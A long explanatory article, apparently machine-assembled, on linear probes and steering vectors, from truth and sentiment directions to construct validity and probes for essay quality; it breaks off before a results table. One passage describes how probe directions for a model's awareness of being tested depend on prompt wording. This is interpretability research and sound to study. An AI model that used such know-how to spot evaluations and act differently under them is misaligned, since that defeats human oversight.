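# Probes and steering vectors for subjective judgements such as quality, rigour and novelty

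## How probes and steering vectors work, and how they were tested on truth and sentiment

A linear probe is a small classifier or regression that uses a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, to predict a property of that text, such as whether a statement is true or a film review is favourable. A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to the activations while the model generates text, which shifts the output towards such a property. Both techniques rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents many high-level properties as directions in the space of its activations.

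Researchers developed probes and steering vectors largely on truth and sentiment. A statement such as "Paris is in France" has a ground truth, a correct label that does not depend on the labeller's opinion. Sentiment has no ground truth, but raters (the people who score or label the texts) mostly agree about it. Quality, rigour and novelty are evaluative concepts, used to rate a text as better or worse in some respect. They are harder because they have no ground truth and raters disagree about them. Whether the two techniques can extract or control such judgements depends on how much each step of the method relied on labels that someone could check.

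### From text to activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both sport and animals, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

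An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, each activation has 4,096 numbers. Most probing work uses the last token's activation, because an activation can contain information only from its own token and the ones before it, so only the last can cover the whole text. This work requires access to a model's internals, so researchers use open models, usually ones with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

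### Fitting a probe

To train a probe, researchers collect labelled texts, run each one through the model and save the activation at a chosen layer and token position. They leave the language model unchanged and fit a linear classifier to most of the saved activations, then test it on the rest.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard version, logistic regression. If h is the activation of a text and μ the average activation over the training texts, the probe estimates the probability that the statement is true as

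p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w to match the estimates to the labels as closely as possible, and the resulting w is the candidate truth direction. Where the labels are graded scores, such as marks out of ten, ridge regression can be used to find a direction instead. It finds the w and b that minimise the sum of (y − w · h − b)² over the texts, plus a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights.

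A probe with 4,096 weights can fit a few hundred texts perfectly even if the labels are random, so the penalty and the held-out test both matter. Poulis and colleagues train on 70% of each dataset and test on the other 30%. They score probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A value near 0 means the probe separates true from false statements but has the order backwards.

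### The difference of means, and steering

A simpler way to get a direction needs no training at all. Average the activations of the positive texts, average those of the negative texts, and subtract:

v = mean(positive) − mean(negative).

To steer, add a multiple of v to the activation during generation: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength.

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096. Two positive texts have activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two negative texts have (1, 2) and (1, 0). The means are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so their difference is v = (3, 1). To score a new text with activation (2, 1), we subtract the overall mean (2.5, 1.5), which leaves (−0.5, −0.5), and take the dot product with v. This gives −1.5 − 0.5 = −2, so the text scores as negative. If we add half of v to the activation, it becomes (3.5, 1.5) and the score rises to 3.

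The same four texts can illustrate a confound, which is a feature that varies with the label and that researchers can mistake for the concept. Suppose the second number tracks text length. The positive texts were then longer on average, so v partly represents length, and steering along v would make the output longer as well as more positive. Researchers usually guard against this with contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts or prompts meant to differ only in the property of interest, so that everything else cancels in the subtraction.

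In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a steering vector from only two words, "Love" and "Hate". They ran each word through a model and subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" at a chosen layer. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the model's activations as it continued a user's prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model produced an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". They chose the layer and the coefficient by search, and middle layers worked best.

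Besides removing confounds, subtraction removes an offset that activations share: in language models they sit well away from zero, all in roughly the same direction. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories and looked up which tokens lay closest to each average. All three averages gave the same list, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". Once they subtracted the mean activation over ordinary training text, the tokens closest to the fantasy vector included "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical". Turning an average over examples of the desired behaviour into a steering vector therefore requires subtracting a second average, taken over either opposite examples or neutral text.

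### Sentiment

In the reference study for sentiment, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used the small open models GPT-2 and Pythia. They generated toy film reviews from a template with slots for an adjective and a verb, and filled both with positive words ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both with negative ones ("horrible", "hated"). They then used five methods to look for a sentiment direction. Logistic regression and the difference of means gave almost the same answer, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The least similar pair of methods had a similarity of 0.73, while a random direction had at most 0.03 with any of them. With examples this clean, the choice of method hardly matters, and the direction depends almost entirely on how the examples are labelled.

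Tigges and colleagues also tested whether a direction fitted to toy reviews tracked sentiment in other text. They projected tokens from ordinary web text onto it and asked GPT-4 to classify the tokens at the two extremes. GPT-4's classifications matched the direction for 78% to 89% of these tokens, depending on the method, though the researchers gave the classifications only a cursory check by hand. The direction also reflected negation. In phrases like "don't doubt it", the word "doubt" scored as negative in the first layer, and in most of their 27 examples the score had changed sign by the tenth.

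Correlations of this kind do not show that the model uses the direction, so the researchers intervened. They took a positive and a negative prompt of equal length and, while the model processed one of them, replaced only the component along the sentiment direction with its value from the other. If the model uses this direction for sentiment, its prediction should flip. On toy reviews, the difference of means flipped 82% of predictions in Pythia-1.4b, and a random direction flipped none. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews labelled by human raters, the difference of means flipped only 17%. A direction that the researchers had optimised on toy data specifically to change the output flipped 54%, but they warn that this method can overfit.

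Deleting the direction had a clearer effect. Tigges and colleagues took treebank reviews that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly and removed the optimised sentiment component at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while removing random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. Steering also worked as expected, and completions of a glowing review became more negative as they subtracted larger multiples of the direction. In a larger test, Turner and colleagues had models continue IMDb film reviews in the opposite sentiment to the opening. They report that their method had the highest success rate of those they compared at turning negative openings positive. Another method did better at turning positive openings negative, but its text was much less fluent.

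Tigges and colleagues left open whether they had found one sentiment direction or the main component shared by several more specific ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) explores the second possibility. It starts from the observation that single concept vectors can vary with the probe's data and training, and examines whether how a word is used changes its sentiment representation beyond a shared direction.

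### Truth

The best-known early use of a truth direction for steering is *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions written to test for popular misconceptions, each with several true and false answers. They turned it into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs labelled true or false, and fitted a separate probe to every attention head of LLaMA-7B (a head is a component within a layer that moves information between tokens). The probes on many heads did no better than guessing, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out pairs.

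For steering, they picked the heads with the most accurate probes and added ασθ to each head's output, where θ is the head's truth direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α sets the size of the shift in standard deviations. For LLaMA-7B, they chose 48 heads and α = 15. Their main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise reach perfect truthfulness by replying "I have no comment" to every question. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, steering raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1%. As α grew, the score rose and then fell, because the model declined to answer more often.

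Li and colleagues also tested the directions, without retuning, on three benchmarks they had not used for fitting. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on the exam questions of MMLU. These gains were much smaller than the gain on TruthfulQA, part of which may well have been specific to that benchmark's style.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) used much easier material in *The Geometry of Truth*. To test whether a model has one representation of truth across different topics and sentence forms, they wrote statements whose truth nobody disputes and which the models very probably got right. The statements covered cities and their countries, Spanish words and their English meanings, and which of two numbers is larger. They added negated versions, and statements joined by "and" or "or".

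Their probes transferred well in the larger models. A probe fitted only to number comparisons ("larger than" together with "smaller than") classified the Spanish statements with more than 95% accuracy in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. Pairing statements with their opposites helped, and Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because it cancels a confound, how closely the names in a statement are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are as closely associated in "Beijing is not in China", which is false, as in "Beijing is in China", which is true, so a probe trained on both kinds of statement can't use the association to predict truth.

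Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their truth probes were only detecting probable text. On the plain city statements, truth and the probability the model assigns to the text correlate at 0.85, so a probe could do well there by tracking probability alone. On the negated statements, the correlation is −0.63. They fitted separate probes to non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so probability alone cannot explain what the truth probes detect.

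Then they intervened. They showed a model two labelled examples and a new Spanish statement, added or subtracted the truth direction at the end of the statement, and measured how far the balance between the answers "TRUE" and "FALSE" moved. On their scale 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled a false statement as true with the confidence it has for genuinely true ones, or the reverse. For the 13-billion-parameter model, with some of the training sets they tried:

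| Texts used for fitting | Method | False → true | True → false |
|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| City statements | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| City statements and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| City statements and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
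| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The gap between the two methods is striking because both classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Li and colleagues found a similar gap on LLaMA-7B, where steering along the difference of means raised their combined score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while using the probe's own weights raised it only to 34.8%. This happens because logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates the two groups, tilting the direction to cancel out interfering features. Under idealised assumptions the resulting direction is Σ⁻¹v, where Σ describes how activations vary within each group. For the four texts in the two-dimensional example, Σ⁻¹v is (10, −4). This separates the groups better than v = (3, 1) does, but its second number is negative even though the positive texts have the higher average there, so steering along it would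 push the second feature the wrong way. A direction that classifies texts well can therefore be a poor one for steering, and accuracy on held-out texts will not reveal this.

In the last row of the table, a direction fitted to likely and unlikely text, with no truth labels, moved the answers almost as much as some truth directions did. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish statements they used for the test. If so, an intervention can have the predicted effect even when the direction represents something other than truth. They also note that, because their statements were simple and uncontroversial, they could not tell truth apart from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

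### How far truth and correctness directions transfer

Early results on transfer between datasets looked encouraging. The online post *How well do truth probes generalise?* fitted about 1,500 probes to Llama-2-13b-chat, using 18 datasets, eight fitting methods and ten layers. Of the probes from middle and late layers, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe fitted directly to the target dataset. The best all-round probe, a difference of means, recovered almost 93% on average. But this measure is lenient. On a two-choice dataset where the best probe is only 60% accurate, random guessing would be 50% accurate and so recover 83%. When a reader raised a similar concern, the post's author replied that the thresholds had seemed sensible.

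Work from 2025 and 2026 is much more sceptical. Some studies test whether probes can detect that a statement in the input is true, and others whether they can detect that the model's own answer is correct. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) studied the correctness of answers in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They fitted probes on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and tested each probe on the other datasets. The probes transferred mostly among the datasets that test recall of facts. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the similarity was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well to each other.

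Training on more varied data did not make the probes transfer well. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, performance dropped substantially. A weighted sum of the directions for the other six tasks also did worse than a probe fitted to the seventh task itself. They attribute these failures to the geometry of the directions, but their results don't establish this. Similarity between directions and success in transfer correlate at 0.59, which leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. Whatever the cause, a correctness probe trained on one kind of task usually worked poorly on another in the models they tested.

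Poulis and colleagues found that whether a truth probe transfers to a new form of input statement depends on the layer, which earlier single-layer studies could not show. They fitted probes to plain city statements in Llama-3.1-8B, and from layer 4 onwards these were nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same form. In layers 4 to 10, however, the probes had an AUROC close to 0 on negated versions of the statements, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Testing only on plain statements would not have revealed this problem, which disappeared in the middle layers.

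Probes also transferred poorly from easy tasks to harder ones. Poulis and colleagues built tasks that need more and more steps to verify, from statements about one city to counts of how many of five cities lie in a given country. A probe fitted to counting over two cities, which a model can solve by a shortcut, scored 0.57 on counting over five. A probe fitted directly to five cities reached 0.82, so the model had a usable direction for the harder task, but it was a different one. When the researchers put the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the truth direction became nearly perpendicular to the one they had found without it, but adding the question improved transfer from arithmetic to factual recall.

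*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) fits this pattern. According to Poulis and colleagues, it found strong transfer across simple logical transformations and weaker transfer to question-answering benchmarks. Two other papers suggest that transfer also depends on the model and the details of the probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) moved correctness probes between three datasets without refitting them. The Llama probe kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label, while the Gemma and Qwen probes did worse on average than that guess. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) tested probes on features that compress the variation across layers into one number. On the same target dataset, probes from different sources sometimes ranked the answers in roughly opposite orders.

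Truth directions could still be real. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed one way they can arise. They trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts. Over a longer period of training, it came to separate true statements from false ones linearly, because doing so helps predict the text that follows. If large models learn truth directions in a similar way, those directions reflect which statements occur together in the training text, and widely shared beliefs could produce much the same direction as facts. That would fit the limit Marks and Tegmark named.

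### What the labels made it possible to check

For truth and sentiment, researchers could check the labels, apply a direction to new material, and make a definite prediction about how an intervention would change the output. All of these checks get weaker as the labels depend less on fact.

Anyone with an atlas can check the labels on statements about cities, and when a probe disagrees with them, the probe is wrong. TruthfulQA's answers are harder to verify. They cite online sources, but one reader of *How well do truth probes generalise?* objected that the benchmark includes questions about consciousness and John F. Kennedy that no answer key can settle.

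Transfer is a fair test because "Paris is in France" and "37 + 15 = 52" are true in the same sense, so a probe that works on one and fails on the other is not detecting truth in general. If two groups of raters had labelled the two datasets by different standards, the labels could have caused the same failure. The interventions also depended on a clear expected result. Marks and Tegmark knew in advance that the probability of "TRUE" should rise, and they could measure by how much. Even so, the direction from likely and unlikely text nearly passed this test.

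Sentiment passed versions of all these checks, even though a review is positive only because people read it that way. The treebank labels record the judgements of raters, GPT-4 judged the tokens from web text, and a classifier trained on sentiment data scored the steered IMDb reviews. Agreed judgements took the place of the facts used to test truth, and the experiments favoured cases where people agree easily, with almost no reviews that divide readers. Few people would dispute that "incredible" is praise and "horrible" is not. For their flipping test on the treebank, Tigges and colleagues reduced the ratings to positive or negative and kept only phrases that Pythia-1.4b already classified correctly, which removed 17% of the examples.

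## What a label of quality, rigour or novelty refers to

We can't check a score of 7 out of 10 for a research paper the way we can check whether Paris is in France. Sometimes a correct answer exists but would take days to work out. In other cases, there is no correct answer beyond what some group of people decides or feels. This difference affects what a probe trained on such scores could find.

### Four ways for ground truth to be missing

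Suppose a mathematician writes, on page 40 of a long proof, that a function is continuous at every point strictly between 0 and 1 and is therefore bounded. This does not follow, because 1/x is also continuous there but grows without limit near 0. The proof has this gap whether or not anyone notices it. But a rater may need days to reach page 40 and may then miss the gap, so labels for validity will contain errors that more careful checking would remove.

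Researchers use citation counts as a proxy label for a paper's importance, because databases hold the counts for millions of papers and nobody has recorded how important each one is. Citation counts also grow with the age of the paper, the size of its field and the fame of its authors, so more checking would not make them a better measure of importance. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a similar problem in American healthcare. Hospitals used software to pick out patients for extra help, and many of these systems used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Cost also depends on access to care, so collecting more cost records would not have fixed the problem. In one such system, only 18% of the selected patients were Black, although racial disparities in health would suggest a higher share.

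Essay scores in a large exam usually come from a rubric, a written list of criteria that trained raters apply. A score can be wrong because a rater misapplied the rubric, but the rubric itself is a choice, and another exam board could give less weight to structure and more to style. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, had LLM judges (language models prompted to score texts) rate emotional-support conversations. When they rewrote a rubric in terms of things a judge can count, the spread of scores among strong judges fell by 85%, though a weak judge hardly improved. The closer agreement does not show that the countable criteria describe good support better than the old ones did.

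Whether a story is moving depends on the reader. Someone whose father has just died may cry at a story that leaves her neighbour unmoved, and neither is mistaken. Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues (2026), in *Data annotations as pedagogical hints*, give an example with four pictures of animals. People typically agree on whether each shows a cat or a dog, but disagree on whether the animal looks calm, neutral or playful. Following Röttger and colleagues, they distinguish prescriptive labelling, which assumes one correct label, from descriptive labelling, which allows several valid ones. They also had students rate how much hair was visible in photographs of skin lesions, and many asked for clearer guidelines to reduce disagreement. Such guidelines would probably have worked, but only by replacing the students' own judgements with a rubric.

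### Rigour, novelty and quality in parts

Quality, rigour and novelty each mix several of these cases. A score for rigour, for example, covers some matters of fact and some on which competent people can disagree.

| Concept | Parts that someone could check | Parts that depend on a convention or a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour | Whether each step of a proof follows; whether the reported averages match the data | How much detail a proof needs; which alternative explanations an experiment must rule out |
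| Novelty | Whether the same result has appeared before | How different a result must be to count as new; whether it is surprising |
| Quality | Errors of fact, grammar and arithmetic | How to weigh clarity against ambition; whether the text is a pleasure to read |

Rigour can be checked more fully than quality or novelty, at least in mathematics. Even there, standards for how much detail a proof needs differ between fields and have changed over time, so two raters can agree that every step of a proof is correct and still disagree about whether it includes enough steps.

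A novelty label depends partly on what the rater has read. Whether anyone has published a result before is a matter of fact, but it is hard to check, and a rater who has not read the earlier paper will score the later one as new. Raters who know all the earlier work can still disagree. If a paper applies a standard method from genetics to the history of languages, one may call it new and another a routine transfer, and no further fact would settle the question. Novelty also depends on the date. A paper that was original in 2015 may describe common knowledge today, but its text has not changed, and a probe works only from the activations that the text produces.

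Quality is the loosest of the three labels because it includes rigour and novelty, along with much else, and a single score doesn't show how raters weighted them. A probe that predicts quality scores well may be detecting careless errors, which careful raters penalise, and none of the judgements in the right-hand column. It could also be detecting a taste the raters share and no errors at all. Separate labels for the parts of quality could distinguish these possibilities, which can't be done with an overall score.

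### Five things a direction could track

Marks and Tegmark could not tell whether a direction represented truth or "commonly believed". Evaluative labels leave more possibilities. If researchers fit a direction to raters' scores for rigour and it predicts new scores well, it might track the papers' rigour, the raters' average score (errors included), the model's own evaluation, the model's prediction of what raters would say, or a surface cue such as length or vocabulary.

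The model's own verdict is the assessment that would determine its answer if someone asked it to judge the paper, and its prediction of the raters is what would determine its answer if someone asked what score the paper received. People easily distinguish the two. A critic, for example, can expect audiences to love a film that she thinks is poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes theories on which someone who calls a joke funny endorses being amused by it, which is different from predicting that people will laugh. Language models learn by predicting text, including reviews, so there is an obvious reason for them to represent what raters would say, but it is less obvious that they also have a separate verdict of their own.

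An invented example shows how the five can differ. A paper presents a new way to choose training data for language models, which raises accuracy from 71% to 74%. According to its appendix, the authors ran their own method ten times and reported the best result, but ran the older method only once, so the gain could easily be luck. The paper is also very well written and uses currently fashionable terms. Three raters who haven't read the appendix each score its rigour at 7, and a fourth who has read it gives a 3.

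| What the direction tracks | Score out of 10 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The rigour of the paper | 2 | The main comparison is unfair |
| The raters' average verdict | 6 | Three of the four raters missed the unfair comparison |
| The model's own verdict | 4 | The model registers that there is only one dataset, but not the unequal number of runs |
| The model's prediction of the raters | 8 | In its training text, papers like this one mostly got good reviews |
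| A surface cue | 9 | The prose is full of fashionable terms |

On most papers these scores would be much closer together, because careful researchers often write well, and this makes the wrong direction hard to notice. Suppose that fashionable prose correlates at 0.8 with rigour across the training papers, that rigour correlates at 0.7 with the raters' scores, and that prose has no further influence on the raters. A direction that tracked only prose would then correlate with the scores at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, while a perfect measure of rigour would reach only 0.7. If the raters also liked fashionable prose for its own sake, the gap would shrink and could reverse. Testing on held-out papers of the same kind would not help, since prose and rigour are correlated there as well.

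Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much a direction can depend on prompt wording. To find a direction for whether a model registers that it is being tested, researchers usually take the difference of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, put the same tasks in every version, and paired each version of one kind with each version of the other to get 36 directions per model. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with only 0.37 for directions from different pairs of wordings.

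Changing only the wording of the "ordinary use" prompt also reversed a conclusion. When Noël did this across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between the probe's score and model size went from +0.94 to −0.82. Surface form also explained much of the probes' success. In the standard evaluation set, the examples of tests were synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the examples of ordinary use were real user requests. A direction built to contain no information about testing still recovered a substantial part of the published scores.

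Noël chose the 36 combinations, so the exact amount of variation is specific to that design. The tasks were also identical on both sides of each contrast, so only the wording could differ. But a researcher who contrasts "write a rigorous proof" with "write a sloppy proof" uses the same construction, and has no better reason to expect another pair of phrases to give the same direction.

### Construct validity

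Psychologists faced this problem with personality tests. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked how to show that a test measures an attribute such as anxiety when no other measure of it is fully valid either. They called such an attribute, which people infer from behaviour and cannot observe directly, a "construct". Construct validity is how well a measurement tracks the construct it is named after.

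Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a psychologist who checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against psychiatrists' ratings. The test shows no rigidity in a patient whom the psychiatrist rated as rigid. The psychiatrist explains that the patient was rather easy-going but leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter, and that this decided the rating. Cronbach and Meehl saw no reason to treat the rating as the standard for judging the test. If the two correlate, we should conclude that they share some common factor. In the same way, a probe that predicts raters' scores for rigour has something in common with the raters, but where the two disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong.

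Cronbach and Meehl compared a test with everything that a theory of the construct predicts, a set of expected relations they called a nomological network. In their hypothetical example, test X correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This could reflect anxiety or academic ambition. If X also correlates at 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, ambition is an unlikely explanation. For rigour, even a small network would predict that the score falls when someone deletes a necessary step from a proof and stays the same when someone polishes the prose.

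Researchers can also use the network to estimate validity numerically. Suppose they define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring this gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity is 36%. That share then lies between 36% and 84%. If a novelty probe correlated at 0.40 with text length, 16% of its variance would likewise be unrelated to novelty, provided that novelty is independent of length.

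A measure can become more trustworthy than the labels that people first used to check it. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, people originally judged temperature by touch, and put some trust in mercury thermometers because the readings agreed with it. But observers agreed more about the readings than about how warm things felt, melting points came out almost constant, and physicists eventually explained why heat makes mercury expand. Today nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. A probe could in principle become more trustworthy than its raters in the same way, but it would need something like the constant melting points, and such regularities are hard to name for the quality of an essay.

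Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas to machine learning, drawing on political science, education and psychology. They separate a construct from its operationalisation, the measurable quantity that stands in for it, and argue that computer scientists often treat the two as the same thing. They break construct validity into seven aspects:

- face validity: whether the measurements look plausible
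- content validity: whether they cover everything relevant to the construct
- convergent validity: whether they agree with other validated measures of it
- discriminant validity: whether they also pick up other constructs
- predictive validity: whether they predict related properties that did not go into them
- hypothesis validity: whether they support what people already believe about the construct
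- consequential validity: what happens when people use them

Agreement between measures can mislead when they rely on the same kind of data. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, software that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. COMPAS counts a new arrest as a new offence, so its scores would probably agree with those of other systems that rely on arrests, but that agreement would give no information about crimes without an arrest or arrests without a crime. Several probes trained on the same raters' scores would agree for the same reason. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to LLM judges. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with a network, and the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

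*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the advice to a direction inside language models. The models moved through a text maze in which an unavoidable wind carried them to a tile worth either plus or minus 15 points. The researchers fitted a direction to good versus bad outcomes and tested whether it tracked how good the outcome was. The direction transferred well between results reported as a number and results reported as a sentence, keeping at least 87% of its advantage over guessing in every model.

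In some runs, the model had read an announcement of the wind three steps earlier. A direction fitted to those runs kept only 24% to 55% of its advantage on runs without an announcement, even though the model saw the same numerical result in both. In Qwen3-4B, adding the direction changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while each of eight control directions changed at most 1%. Removing the direction barely changed the announcement's effect on behaviour.

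So a direction can predict its label, survive a change of wording and steer behaviour without tracking what its name suggests. The researchers could discover this because they held the outcome fixed at exactly 15 points while changing the history. Nobody can be as confident of holding an essay's quality fixed. Their result also counts against only one understanding of a good outcome. Some psychological theories hold that how good an outcome feels depends on what one expected, in which case the announcement should matter.

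### Whether there is a property to find

Philosophers of value disagree about what quality is, and the answer determines what a perfect probe for quality would track. Robust realists hold that values exist independently of human responses, much as the shape of a tennis ball does. If they are right, every rater could be wrong about the same essay, and a direction could in principle track something they all missed.

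Others hold that evaluative properties are response-dependent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* gives a general form: x has the property if and only if subject S would have response R to x in circumstances C. For example, a story is moving if and only if ordinary readers would feel moved on reading it without distractions. What the label refers to then depends largely on who S is. If S means the actual raters under their actual working conditions, the property is their typical verdict, and two of the five candidates become one. If S means well-informed readers with plenty of time, the three raters who skipped the appendix are poor evidence of what S would say. C also needs an independent description. Defining it as "whatever it takes to get the answer right" explains nothing, since even being round would then count as response-dependent.

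Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, addresses the possibility that people's responses do not converge, a recurring problem for such theories. If half of all careful readers would find a story moving and half would not, the theory gives no single answer unless it names a narrower group. Averaging the readers' scores would still give a number in the middle, but that number would not represent a typical reader's verdict.

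Fitting-attitude theories define value in terms of human responses but allow those responses to be mistaken. On this view, a joke is funny if amusement is a fitting response to it, and even normal people in standard conditions can be amused when amusement isn't fitting. A probe that perfectly predicted every rater's judgements could therefore be wrong about quality, as it could under realism.

A further argument suggests that things given the same evaluative label have no common feature beyond people's attitudes to them. The philosopher Jesse Prinz lists lying, polluting, vandalising and other immoral acts and asks what they share, apart from people frowning on them. The same question applies to a good proof, a good ghost story and a good funeral speech. If they share only approval, a direction that worked for all three would have to track actual or predicted approval. A model could still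 have such a direction, because its layers can turn very different features into the same prediction. But the argument gives a reason to expect that a direction fitted to features of good proofs would fail on ghost stories.

W. B. Gallie gave a different explanation for why such disagreements last. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he imagines a game like skittles with no points or referees, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction and a third for spin. Each team's supporters call their own team the champions and try to win over the others. They all recognise that speed, direction and spin matter, but they rank them differently, and no general principle can decide between the rankings.

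Gallie argued that concepts such as art and democracy praise an achievement with several parts, which people can rank in different orders. The standards for the achievement shift unpredictably, and each side knows that others use the concept differently. Because these conditions would also fit a confusion in which people use one word for two unrelated things, Gallie added that all sides must look back to a shared model of excellence, and that their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or develop it. He thought that disputes over such concepts are genuine, and that respectable arguments keep them going even though no argument can end them.

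Jacobs and Wallach call quality an essentially contested construct, although they mean the quality of people competing for an opportunity. The quality of a paper seems to fit too, since researchers in the same field can admire the same classic papers and still rank clarity, ambition and care differently. Rigour fits only in part. Gallie contrasted contested concepts with scientific hypotheses, which researchers can usually decide between using accepted methods. They can usually settle whether a step in a proof follows in the same way. But whether a proof is rigorous enough if it needs a computer to check hundreds of cases looks more like Gallie's example of a dispute over who the champions are.

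When a concept is contested, no single validation can satisfy everyone. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist takes "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, so evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness can convince the first that it does not. Similarly, a direction fitted to the scores of raters who value ambition could pass every test those raters would set but fail the tests of raters who value care. Jacobs and Wallach recommend stating which understanding of a concept a measurement is meant to capture. For a probe, that means choosing the understanding before collecting labels.

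## Reading the quality of essays and research papers from activations

Student essays are the easiest texts to use for testing whether a probe can detect quality, because exam boards have already chosen rubrics and collected thousands of scores. Research papers are harder because the labels that are easy to get in bulk, citation counts and journal rankings, are only proxies for quality.

### Probes tested on new essay questions

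Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activations as Features*, used ASAP, a public collection of essays by American school students from the Automated Student Assessment Prize competition. The collection has eight parts, one for each essay question. Raters gave every essay an overall score, and for two of the questions they also scored separate traits. An extension called ASAP++ adds trait scores for the other six. The traits include content, organisation, word choice, sentence fluency and conventions such as spelling and punctuation.

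The researchers gave a model the essay question, the essay and an instruction to evaluate the essay on one trait. They saved the output of every attention head at the last token and fitted a separate ridge regression to each head. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers of 32 heads, so this gives 1,024 probes. Each probe predicts the score, rescaled to 0–1, from the 128 numbers in its head's output.

The probes were trained on seven of the eight questions and tested on the remaining one, with each question held out in turn. A probe tested on a question it was trained on could succeed by detecting words that good answers to that question tend to contain, which would not help much on a new question.

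To measure agreement with the raters, they used quadratic weighted kappa, the standard metric in essay scoring. It compares the squared gaps between the two sets of scores with the gaps expected by chance:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap after shuffling the scores among the essays).

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose raters give four essays scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a probe gives them 2, 2, 3 and 3. The average squared gap is 0.5. The gap expected by chance, found by pairing every probe score with every rater score, is 1.5, so κ = 1 − 0.5/1.5 = 0.67. The probe never scores a weaker essay above a stronger one, but κ is a third below its maximum because the probe's scores are too close to the middle of the scale.

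Chi and colleagues compared their probes with six earlier systems for scoring new questions, from PAES, which Ridley and colleagues published in 2020, to KAES, which Li and Pan published in 2025. Some of the results were:

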